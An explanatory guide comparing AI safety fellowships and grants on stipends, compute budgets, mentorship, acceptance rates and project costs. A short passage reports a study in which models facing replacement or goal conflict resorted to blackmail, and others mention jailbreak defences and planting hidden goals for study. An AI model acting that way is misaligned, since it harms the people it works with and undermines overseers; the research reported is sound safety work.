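# Joining an AI safety fellowship for compute, API credits and mentors

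## What the fellowships provide, and who gets in

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through human misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a fixed-term research program, usually three to six months long, in which newcomers work on a project under a mentor. Newcomers are usually advised to apply to one before trying to do research alone. The reason given is that a fellowship provides money for experiments, access to AI models, experienced guidance and deadlines, which independent researchers (those without an employer, university or program supporting them) have to find on their own.

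Compute means processing power for experiments, usually from rented GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A researcher who wants to retrain a model or study what happens inside it needs a copy running on hardware they control. A compute budget is the money a program lets a fellow spend on GPUs, model access and similar research costs. If a high-end GPU rents for $3 an hour, a budget of $16,000 a month pays for about seven running continuously.

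API credits are narrower, since they only prepay for use of one company's models over the internet. The researcher sends text and gets text back, but can't access the model's internals, which stay on the company's servers. People outside fellowships can get credits too. Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 of credits, valid for 12 months on its public models.

The stipend covers the fellow's living expenses and is separate from the research budget. A mentor is an experienced researcher who proposes or shapes the project and meets the fellow regularly. A research manager works for the program and helps fellows plan, meet deadlines and get the most from their mentor.

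### Current terms

Four programs come up most often in the advice. MATS is a nonprofit that runs cohorts in Berkeley and London. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs the Fellows Program. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts small teams to work on papers, and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs part-time mentees with mentors online. Two other programs are useful for comparison. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Fellowship as a pilot, and the Berkeley research center Constellation runs Astra, whose technical terms appear in the center's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

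| Program and cohort | Length | Hours | Place | Stipend | Compute or credits | Mentorship | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Full-time | Berkeley or London; remote by exception | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $8,000 on others | Mentor from a company, nonprofit or institute | Research project |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | 4 months | 40 a week | US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week (May and July 2026 cohorts) | About $15,000 a month | Anthropic researchers, who pitch projects | Public output such as a paper |
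| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 | 13 weeks | Full-time | London, in person | £15,000 in total | No sum published | One supervisor for a team of 3–4 | One submitted paper per team |
| SPAR, Spring 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 a week | Remote | None (2025 terms) | Up to $30,000 per project, on application | Mentor gives 2–10 hours a week | Demo Day presentation, often a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | Nearly 5 months | Not stated | Berkeley or remote | Monthly, sum not announced | API credits and compute support, sums not announced | OpenAI mentors | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
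| Constellation's Astra, technical stream, September 2026 | About 5 months | Full-time | Berkeley; London hub for UK fellows | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month | Weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager | Research project with a host organization |

The stipends are further apart than they look, because the programs quote them over different periods. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for its May and July 2026 cohorts, or about $16,700 a month. That is twice what Astra pays and more than two and a half times the MATS stipend, though MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. For January 2027, Anthropic advertised $4,615 a week in its economics and policy workstream, or about $240,000 a year. LASR pays £15,000, roughly £5,000 a month, and also provides food, office space and flights. SPAR told mentees on its 2025 site to assume that they would not be paid, so anyone who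 joins needs another income or free evenings.

Compute goes mostly to people doing experiments. Astra's strategy and governance fellows receive the same $8,400 a month as the technical fellows, but instead of a compute budget, Constellation lists $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences.

### What the support amounts to in practice

A budget in dollars lets fellows choose their tools. A fellow at MATS or Astra can rent GPUs to study an openly downloadable model one month and pay for queries to several companies' models the next. Credits from a single company can only be spent on that company's models, and they are no use for a project that has to examine a model's internals. OpenAI's fellowship includes "compute support" as well as credits, so its fellows may well get GPU time, but applicants cannot tell from the announcement how much.

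The company programs mostly don't give fellows access to unreleased models or internal tools. OpenAI rules out access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, which anyone with the money can use. A company fellowship therefore differs from MATS mainly in offering the company's own researchers as mentors and giving a possible employer a closer look at the fellow.

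SPAR's $30,000 is the most a project can receive, and the project has to apply for it. The grant covers the whole project, so a team of four that won the full sum would have $2,500 per person per month. That is still far more than most people would spend on experiments with their own money. LASR publishes no figure, so an applicant with an expensive idea would do well to ask before accepting a place.

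Few fellows simply pursue their own idea. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose among them and shape the details. SPAR mentors write the proposal first and then pick the mentees who will work on it. LASR Labs participants spend the first week comparing and criticizing a handful of candidate projects. LASR then matches them into teams by preference, and each team spends the remaining 12 weeks on one paper with three or four authors. A LASR fellow has colleagues on the same problem every day but shares the credit. MATS warned in its call for the summer 2025 cohort that mentors differ considerably in how much they influence the choice of project, and in whether they focus on low-level details or high-level strategy.

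Fellows get limited time with their mentors. In the same call, MATS promised at least one hour a week with the mentor, plus more frequent messages on Slack. Astra promises a weekly meeting. SPAR's range of 2 to 10 hours a week is the mentor's total time on the project, which may be split among several people because SPAR lets mentors take on as many mentees as they like. A full-time fellow therefore spends most of a forty-hour week working alone or with peers. To add to the mentor's support, both Astra and MATS, in its summer 2026 terms, provide a research manager.

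The programs also differ in their mentors. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic named mentors including Jan Leike, Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini and Ethan Perez, all established researchers. The mentors listed in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* include Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research and Owain Evans of Truthful AI. They also include people from Anthropic and OpenAI, who take part through their own companies' fellowships, so the programs share some senior mentors. LASR draws its supervisors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research and universities.

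SPAR requires less research experience of its mentors than the other programs do, because it needs so many of them to run its projects, of which there were more than 130 in spring 2026. It typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, though some come from Google DeepMind, RAND and leading universities. The quality of supervision therefore probably varies more within SPAR than between the other programs, so an applicant to SPAR is mainly choosing a mentor.

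### How fast the budgets have grown

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave each fellow $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks, or roughly $4,300 a month. It raised the figure to $8,000 a month in autumn 2026, and for Winter 2027 the ceiling on technical tracks is $16,000 a month, about 3.7 times the summer rate. A technical fellow can now spend up to about $44,000 over 12 weeks. This comparison slightly overstates the increase, because the $16,000 is a limit and many projects will cost less.

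The stipend changed much less, from $15,000 for 12 weeks (about $5,400 a month) to $5,000 a month in autumn and $6,400 in winter. In summer 2026 a MATS fellow had less money for experiments than for living, but by winter a technical fellow could have two and a half times as much for experiments as for living.

When Anthropic announced its fellowship pilot in 2024, it planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work for six months from March 2025. It offered them $2,100 a week and a shared pool worth about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute, human data and other research costs. By July 2025 the monthly figure had risen to about $15,000, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Offers $2,100 Weekly Stipend and $15K Compute Budget* (2025), and it has stayed there since. But the program now lasts four months, so the total is still about $60,000 per fellow, to be spent over a shorter period.

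Pay and headcount have grown in Anthropic's fellowship. The weekly stipend rose by 83% between the pilot and the mid-2026 cohorts, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

MATS, Anthropic and Astra now offer similar compute budgets for technical work, at $15,000 to $16,000 a month. More advanced programs can offer more. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an overview of entry routes into the field, lists a MATS Residency of 6 to 24 months with no preset cap on compute. But the residency takes at most 30 people a year and expects them to bring their own research agenda.

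### Who gets in

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, the first cohort with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. It also became more selective about mentors, accepting every applicant in summer 2022 and 27% for Winter 2026. The mentor acceptance rate for summer 2025 was in between. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 prospective mentors applied and 57 took part, so at most half got in.

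The program grew over the same period. MATS's *Summer 2022* records 31 fellows and 7 mentors, more than four fellows to each mentor. Summer 2025 had 98 fellows, fewer than two to a mentor, and MATS now describes a typical cohort as about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Places are now better, measured by mentors per fellow, but much harder to get because applications grew faster than the number of places. A 33% acceptance rate with 31 fellows implies fewer than a hundred applicants in 2022, compared with more than two thousand four years later.

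MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a full breakdown for summer 2026, when 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers. On the closest available comparison, admission was slightly harder again than in 2025, when the rate was about 7% among people who completed all stages. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* supports this, listing 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, of which the 98 fellows make up 6.7%. The 4.3% rate for 2025 has a different denominator because it counts everyone who entered the first stage.

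The 2026 process had three stages. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly missed a minimum bar, and 90% passed. Language models then graded the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics, which removed about 60% of them. The 804 who remained applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Two thirds of those ranked got offers, and the rest went on a waiting list. Offers went to 6.4% of applicants who had selected the empirical track, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure, though many people selected more than one track.

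MATS's grading formula for its empirical track put newcomers to the field at a disadvantage. Research skills counted for half the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the chosen mentors' work, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. If two applicants had identical marks on everything, the one with distant experience would get a total 20% lower than the one with directly relevant experience. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook, and it may well still do so at the interview stage.

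Anthropic is even more selective. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, reports that Anthropic's fall 2025 cohort had 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%. The guide estimates 3–10% for the other full-time paid fellowships, which is a guess but fits the MATS numbers. Pivotal, another research fellowship, reports a typical rate of about 3% and a range of 1–5% for programs like it. LASR Labs, Astra and OpenAI give no rate in their calls for applications.

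Only SPAR has an acceptance rate high enough to make the advice practical for a large share of those who hear it. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in fall 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that rise is probably because keener and better-prepared people send more applications. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Many mentees have no research experience, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

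Work and visa rules also limit which programs some applicants can join. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada and must live there during the program. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international. LASR and Astra help with visas, and SPAR is remote, so visas are mostly not an issue there.

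Nearly all the full-time programs say applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier work in AI safety, but the people who get in tend to have more than the minimum. The *Roadmap* estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median fellow in a full-time paid program has one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or something equivalent. If that is roughly right, many newcomers who are advised to join a fellowship will have to do some research before they can get into a full-time one.

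## The case for joining and the case for working without a fellowship

People who recommend fellowships argue that the parts of a fellowship are more useful together than separately. A stipend lets a newcomer work full-time for several months, a mentor steers them away from weak questions, a research budget lets them run experiments without waiting for money each time, and a deadline makes them finish something. A GPU budget does little for someone with only five free hours a week, and someone who works full-time without a mentor may spend months on a question an expert would have dismissed in ten minutes.

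People who prefer to work alone answer that a newcomer can now get most of a fellowship's benefits separately, start sooner and choose their own research question.

### Twelve weeks at MATS, thirteen at LASR

MATS took applications for its summer 2026 cohort until January 18 and planned to tell successful applicants their mentor between mid-March and early April, when it made offers. The program ran from June to August. Most fellows spend the early weeks working out a project with their mentor and usually write it up as a research plan, the first of two milestones. They then revise the plan as results come in and check in regularly with the mentor and a research manager. The second milestone is a poster, which fellows present to people from the field at a symposium.

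MATS decides who gets an extension (further funded months after the main program) based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestone work, so a fellow who makes little progress in twelve weeks may not get the next six months of funding. Someone working alone can set the same milestones, but usually nothing happens if they miss them.

The benefit of check-ins with staff is less clear. When MATS surveyed fellows after the winter 2023–24 program, the median fellow reported that research management had helped them get 10% more done and gain 10 productive hours. Ten hours is only about 2.5% of a ten-week full-time program, so either the managers mainly helped fellows use their time better or the fellows were guessing. Mentors seem to matter more. In the same cohort, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable element of the program, and in another MATS cohort,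 61% said at least half the value came from their mentor.

Teams at LASR Labs work to a deadline for a paper, which can be a preprint or a submission to a workshop or conference. LASR teams had three papers in the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. LASR sets aside a whole week for choosing a project because it thinks two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that people often need years to learn to tell them apart. LASR participants have the staff's help with that judgment, while MATS fellows rely mostly on one mentor. Both start with some guidance, whereas an independent researcher starts from scratch.

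Deadlines are also a drawback because they favor questions that can be answered in time. Twelve weeks suits an experiment with a clear result much better than a slow theoretical question, and a fellow who wants a job afterwards has good reason to pick the experiment.

### The shortage of mentors

Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. He says researchers take a long time to train, many people drop out on the way, and much of what they need to learn is know-how that experts can't easily write down. Newcomers therefore have to learn as apprentices, and few people can take them on. MATS was then accepting about 15% of applicants. Kidd added that many of those rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find anything better, and that independent research was worse for them.

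The mentors' answers support him. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them told MATS that an additional fellow would take time from their own projects. MATS regarded mentor time as its limiting constraint and said it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

But MATS rejected most of the people who applied to mentor in its Winter 2026 program, so the shortage is of mentors who meet its standard. Someone with a lower standard or a narrower question may find useful guidance elsewhere. Kidd's argument also gives people a strong reason to accept an offer, but most applicants never get one.

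Employers describe a similar shortage. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. They said organizations lack senior people to supervise new hires, even where money is available, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality drops. The organizations therefore want people who need very little supervision. They rely most on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellow leaves with a mentor who can vouch for them, while an independent researcher may have nobody to do so even after publishing good work.

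MATS presents these findings as impressions, not statistics, and they favor the kind of program it runs. But it also reported complaints from interviewees, who said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some would have preferred four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

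The interviewees also expected AI to raise the standard juniors must meet. Experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that others later have to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to care more about research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions and drop bad ones without constant guidance.

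That makes a good mentor more valuable, since newcomers probably learn taste best by working beside someone who has it. It makes a fellowship less valuable if the fellow mainly carries out someone else's plan. Independent researchers can now hand an AI agent much of the coding that once needed a colleague, but they still have to judge the result themselves.

### What working alone saves

The most obvious advantage of working without a fellowship is not having to wait for one to start. MATS fellows waited more than four months between the January deadline and the June start. LASR's Winter 2027 applicants had to apply by September 20 for a program that begins on January 11. But *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) announced a nine-week London program that started only eight weeks after its deadline.

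Defenders of fellowships can fairly reply that applicants can keep working while they wait. MATS says most people finish its general application in one to two hours. The later stages take longer and can include coding tests, work tests and interviews, but some of that work is also research practice. For winter 2023–24, the mentor Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem. The wait mainly delays people who put off starting until they hear back.

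Working alone also lets researchers choose their own question. This is a large advantage for someone who already has a good one, and working alone may be the only way to pursue a question that no mentor works on. It is riskier for a beginner, for the reason LASR gives for its first week. They could spend half a year doing a project well without anyone telling them that it doesn't matter much.

Most full-time fellowships expect people to move to Berkeley or London for three to five months, which is hard for anyone with children, a lease or a job they can't leave. Part-time remote programs such as SPAR avoid this. But people who move also make connections that are difficult to make remotely. The median fellow in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators.

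### Money and credits for independent researchers

Someone without an affiliation can apply for more money than the usual advice suggests. BlueDot, a UK organization that runs courses on AI safety, has made 1,359 awards worth $4.3 million through its *Rapid Grants*, or about $3,200 each. According to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, most of the first 77 paid for compute and API credits, typically a few hundred dollars at a time. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* fund full-time work, with 84 awards averaging about $63,000, or roughly ten months of the MATS stipend for Winter 2027.

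The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, many of them small and speculative, closed in 2026. EA Funds, which hosted it, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund that also accepts applications from individuals. The new fund started with only about $1 million, so seven grants near the top of its usual range would use up the money unless it raises more. It has also warned that replies will be slow at first. Some of the old managers plan to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

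The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combine grants with office space and computing hardware in San Francisco and Berlin. The grants database Granted AI lists individuals anywhere in the world as eligible. But the institute considers applications for money alone only in exceptional cases, so this route suits people willing to move.

Credits from the AI companies are harder for independent researchers to get than they look. OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with limited resources, but its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* restricts the credits to research nonprofits and people actively affiliated with a university or other research organization, which on paper excludes most independent researchers. Anthropic offers far more in *Expanding support for scientists* and lets any researcher apply, but it set up the program for scientific fields such as biology,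 so an AI safety project might not qualify.

| Scheme, late 2026 | Amount | Without an affiliation? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Yes | Decision in about 5 days; short report at the end; no payments to China, India, Russia and 20 other countries |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | Yes | Full-time work; evidence of recent progress; weekly updates; same countries excluded |
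| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Typically under $150,000 | Yes | Mainly early-stage projects |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | $10,000–$100,000 | Yes | Open-source results; priority for people who join a hub |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Yes | Scientific research |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | No | Reviews four times a year; credits expire after 12 months |

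Anthropic also has an External Researcher Access Program, which gives free API credits for AI safety and alignment research but no access to unreleased models. *The 2026 Founder's Guide to Free AI/API Credits*, a roundup for startups, lists the award as $1,000. The nonprofit FAR.AI funds independent researchers too, but only those whom established experts nominate, according to its *Grantmaking* page. A newcomer is unlikely to know such an expert before doing a fellowship.

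One option for researchers without an institutional affiliation is fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organization receives and administers their grant. In spring 2026 the Cambridge organization Meridian offered this through an in-person week listed as the *AI Safety Research Accelerator*. The organizers said it removed the need for a university or nonprofit affiliation.

These grants replace a fellowship's money fairly well, and some of them replace part of its structure. A Career Transition grantee sends BlueDot a weekly note on what they produced and what changed in their thinking, and has regular conversations about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, which is close to the support a research manager gives. BlueDot may also introduce grantees to experts who can give feedback, but it doesn't promise a researcher who will follow the project from week to week. The larger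 grants require some evidence of ability, so a complete beginner may have to start with a few hundred dollars and a small project.

### Dependence on the sponsor

Some critics accept that fellowships help newcomers but worry that fellows come to depend on the organization that supplies their projects, their API credits and perhaps their next job.

The case for working without a fellowship is strongest when a company runs the program. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects that match the company's research priorities, and the company sometimes uses the results directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made the work a key part of its deployment safeguards. That is useful safety research, and fellows do help shape their projects. But a company seems much less likely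 to pitch a project on whether its release decisions are sound, or whether it should build its models at all.

As a nonprofit, MATS avoids much of this problem. Its mentors have come from government bodies, think tanks and independent evaluators as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow who wants distance from the companies can apply to mentors outside them. Independent researchers also have to satisfy funders, and BlueDot wants a credible link between the work and lower catastrophic risk, but the applicant writes the proposal. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to ideas it would not have known to ask for, which is a good argument for having some researchers outside the fellowships.

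Fellows may hold back criticism. More than a third of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time, so a current fellow has an obvious reason to stay on good terms. But Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and some of it is uncomfortable for the industry. In one study, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, models from across the labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail.

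The study is good evidence that fellows can publish bad news about AI models, but weaker evidence that they could publish bad news about their sponsor alone, because a finding about the whole industry harms each company less. A list of publications also can't show which projects nobody proposed.

A nonprofit program doesn't remove the incentive either. MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension and found that most fellows were aiming for jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Those fellows have reason to be careful no matter who pays their stipend.

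Independent researchers depend on the companies in a different way if they study closed models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* reminds safety researchers that the company's usage policies still apply to them and tells those suspended in error to appeal. Someone who tests how a closed model can be misused could lose access mid-project, a risk they would avoid by using an openly downloadable model.

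The last worry is that the work will stop when the funding runs out. MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort gives some support for this. Fellows listed their obstacles to a career in AI safety at the start and end of the program. Mentorship, finding collaborators and writing grant proposals were among the obstacles that shrank most, while funding became a bigger one. Timing explains some of that increase, because the fellows had just secured a stipend when they first answered and were about to lose it when they answered again. But funding was still a real problem. To continue into the extension, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and 30 got the money.

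By January 2026, MATS had changed its terms to offer a fully funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 75% of fellows were continuing into it. For those fellows, the twelve-week program lasts 9 to 15 months in total, which also gives employers the longer period in which to assess them that they asked for in the interviews. Pivotal offers up to six more months of funding, mentorship and workspace for strong projects.

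However, MATS found in spring 2024 that mentors were less engaged in the extension than in the main program, and fellows relied more on research managers. The quarter of fellows who don't continue into the extension have to look for a job or a grant after three months, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for most of the 2024 extensions, has closed.

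## How far access to compute decides research output

The fellowships offer large and growing compute budgets on the assumption that newcomers can't afford the experiments they want to run. But the MATS mentor Neel Nanda works in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer, and in September 2025 he told newcomers that this field is unusually easy to learn alone. He said it has plenty of teaching materials, experiments give quick feedback and the work doesn't take much compute. He also recommends programs like MATS, mainly for regular contact with an experienced researcher.

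If compute were the main limit on researchers, those with more of it should produce much more influential work. Two recent studies of published AI papers offer some evidence on whether they do.

### Hardware and citations

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. They tested a language model on 400 papers they had labeled by hand, then used it to find which GPUs each paper reported. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest setup by the chip's theoretical top speed. They ranked the paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year on the same topic. Only 5,360 papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. The citation analysis uses 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, because newer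 ones have had less time to collect citations.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by hardware held 84–90% of the total reported capability but received only 27–32% of the citations. If hardware were unrelated to citations, these papers would have received about 20%, so they did better than chance, but far less well than their share of the hardware would suggest. About 14.5% of the top fifth were among the most-cited tenth of papers, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

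Chen and colleagues then adjusted for year, conference, topic, team size and the number of organizations involved. Papers that used ten times as much hardware typically ranked 3.52 percentile points higher by citations, which puts them ahead of another three or four papers in every hundred in their group. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained only 0.42 percentage points more of the variation in citation rank. Knowing how many GPUs a paper used therefore barely improves a prediction of its rank if its topic, conference and team size are already known.

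Percentile ranks understate differences among the most cited papers, because citations are very unevenly spread. Moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile adds only one point but can mean a big jump in citations. When Chen and colleagues used raw citation counts, ten times the hardware was associated with 61% more expected citations. Hardware therefore seems to matter more for the rare, very highly cited paper than for an ordinary good one, and a newcomer's first project is much more likely to produce the latter.

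Part of the link probably comes from reputation. On a slightly smaller set of papers, the estimate fell from 3.13 to 2.74 points when Chen and colleagues controlled for the authors' earlier citations, experience and institutional standing.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It also includes a survey of 229 first authors about the resources they used. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used very large clusters, which raised the mean to 46.

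Only papers on pre-training reported significantly more GPUs than the others. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and just 13% of the papers were about it. Most of the rest adapted existing models or studied how they behave, as most empirical safety projects do.

Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that citations were more consistently linked to the number of GPUs than to newer chips. It is therefore hard to say whether researchers gain more from better chips or from more of them.

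*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were generally more concerned about talent and data than about compute. The exception was people who already used a lot of compute and wanted more. According to CSET, the Georgetown University center that ran the survey, academics spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported similar levels of hardware use. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it predates AI agents that can run up large bills by doing experiments themselves.

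### What citation counts miss

Citations don't show whether a lack of compute would stop a newcomer from finishing a good project. Chen and colleagues looked only at papers accepted by leading conferences, so their data leave out projects that were abandoned because GPUs cost too much. Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 613 that were rejected by or withdrawn from one conference. The unsuccessful papers had used somewhat less compute on average, but the two groups were very similar overall. This comparison also leaves out abandoned projects, since even the unsuccessful authors had enough compute to finish and submit a paper.

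Researchers with many GPUs tend to have other advantages, such as experienced colleagues, which could make compute look more important than it is. But poor measurement usually makes a real relationship look weaker. Papers usually report the size of a setup but not how long it ran, so eight GPUs could mean an afternoon's work or several months'. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than they had reported in the paper. Some of the extra GPUs were used for unpublished experiments.

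Neither study includes spending on API calls, so a project that only queries a company's model can appear to have used no compute. The studies also cover AI research in general. In AI safety, a paper can be useful because one company changes its safeguards after reading it, even if few other researchers cite it.

### What different safety projects need

The averages combine very different kinds of project. Theory and governance work needs almost no compute, while compute for an experimental project can cost anywhere from a few dollars to more than a fellowship can pay.

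Interpretability work on small open models needs relatively little compute. In one beginner's exercise, the researcher records a small model's internal activity on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and calculates the average difference between the two sets. The researcher then adds that difference to the model's activity while it writes, to see whether its answers become more cheerful. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that people often use for this, runs on an ordinary laptop.

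Somewhat larger models need a rented GPU, but it can be an inexpensive one. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, gave a typical price of $0.41 an hour for an RTX A4500, a workstation card, in mid-November 2026. The price had more than doubled in a week, but a full week of nonstop use would still have cost less than $70.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on new examples. A safety researcher might use it to give a model a hidden goal, then test whether other people can discover it. A single run on a small model can take little compute, but researchers usually need to repeat it with different data and settings to check that the result wasn't a fluke. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at a task, tends to take more compute because the model has to generate many attempts before it improves.

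For this kind of work, many researchers rent the H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the chip rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices, running four H100s continuously for a week costs about $1,800 to $2,400. A grant of a few hundred dollars, like many of BlueDot's early ones, would pay for about a day.

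The cost of testing models through an API depends mostly on how long each test is. Suppose a researcher tests 16 models on 500 scenarios, ten times each, for a total of 80,000 runs. The study costs $800 if each run is a short question costing one cent, but $80,000 if each run is a long AI agent task costing a dollar. The researcher can spend less by testing fewer models or repeating each scenario fewer times, but the results will be less certain.

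Professional evaluators have trouble paying for larger tests too. Tests that can accurately measure models' hacking skills are becoming too expensive as the tests grow and use more compute, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

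Before a model's release, these evaluators often share a single API connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Some get only days to do their work. A larger budget wouldn't help them much, because the company developing the model decides how much access they get. Newcomers mostly avoid this problem by studying models that are already public.

In the last kind of project, AI agents do much of the research, including writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task in which people already compete publicly. It spent more than $10,000, and experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This work aimed to make AI more capable, but a safety project that used agents to run training experiments would have similar costs.

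METR thinks a more efficient setup would have been much cheaper, since its agents had constant access to four H100 servers and probably ran more experiments than they needed. It also estimated that the better models matched or beat human researchers on the same budget up to the low thousands of dollars, above which people achieved more. The weakest models made no real progress. AI companies have released stronger models since July, so the budget at which people become the better choice has probably risen. But at least on that task, a researcher couldn't expect results to keep improving in proportion to spending on agents.

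### The price of a median project

In a survey by Hao and colleagues, authors reported a median project length of 123 days. Running four GPUs day and night for that long uses 4 × 24 × 123 = 11,808 GPU-hours, which would cost $32,400 to $41,700 at the October H100 prices.

This is a ceiling for a project of that size, because the GPUs would normally sit idle for much of it while people read, write code, work out why something failed and write up the results. If the GPUs ran for a quarter of the time, the cost would be $8,100 to $10,400. Newer chips cost considerably more per hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, although a faster chip also needs fewer hours for the same work.

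A MATS technical fellow's full Winter 2027 budget, about $44,000, would cover even the ceiling on H100s. An independent researcher with the largest BlueDot Rapid Grant, $20,000, could pay for the quarter-time version about twice. BlueDot's average grant, about $3,200, would pay for one H100 running nonstop for five to seven weeks, enough for many small projects but not for the median project.

A fellow's budget of $16,000 a month would not cover using AI agents as heavily as people do at a leading company. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the fellow's budget would last less than seven days, with nothing left for GPUs. Twenty working days would cost $48,000, three times the monthly budget.

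| Resources | Price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX A4500 for a week, nonstop | $0.41 an hour | About $70 |
| Four H100s for a week, nonstop | $2.74–$3.53 per GPU-hour | $1,800–$2,400 |
| Four H100s for 123 days, a quarter of the time | $2.74–$3.53 per GPU-hour | $8,100–$10,400 |
| Four H100s for 123 days, nonstop | $2.74–$3.53 per GPU-hour | $32,400–$41,700 |
| Four B200s for 123 days, nonstop | $9.52 per GPU-hour | About $112,000 |
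| AI agents at the OpenAI median, 20 days | $2,400 a day | $48,000 |

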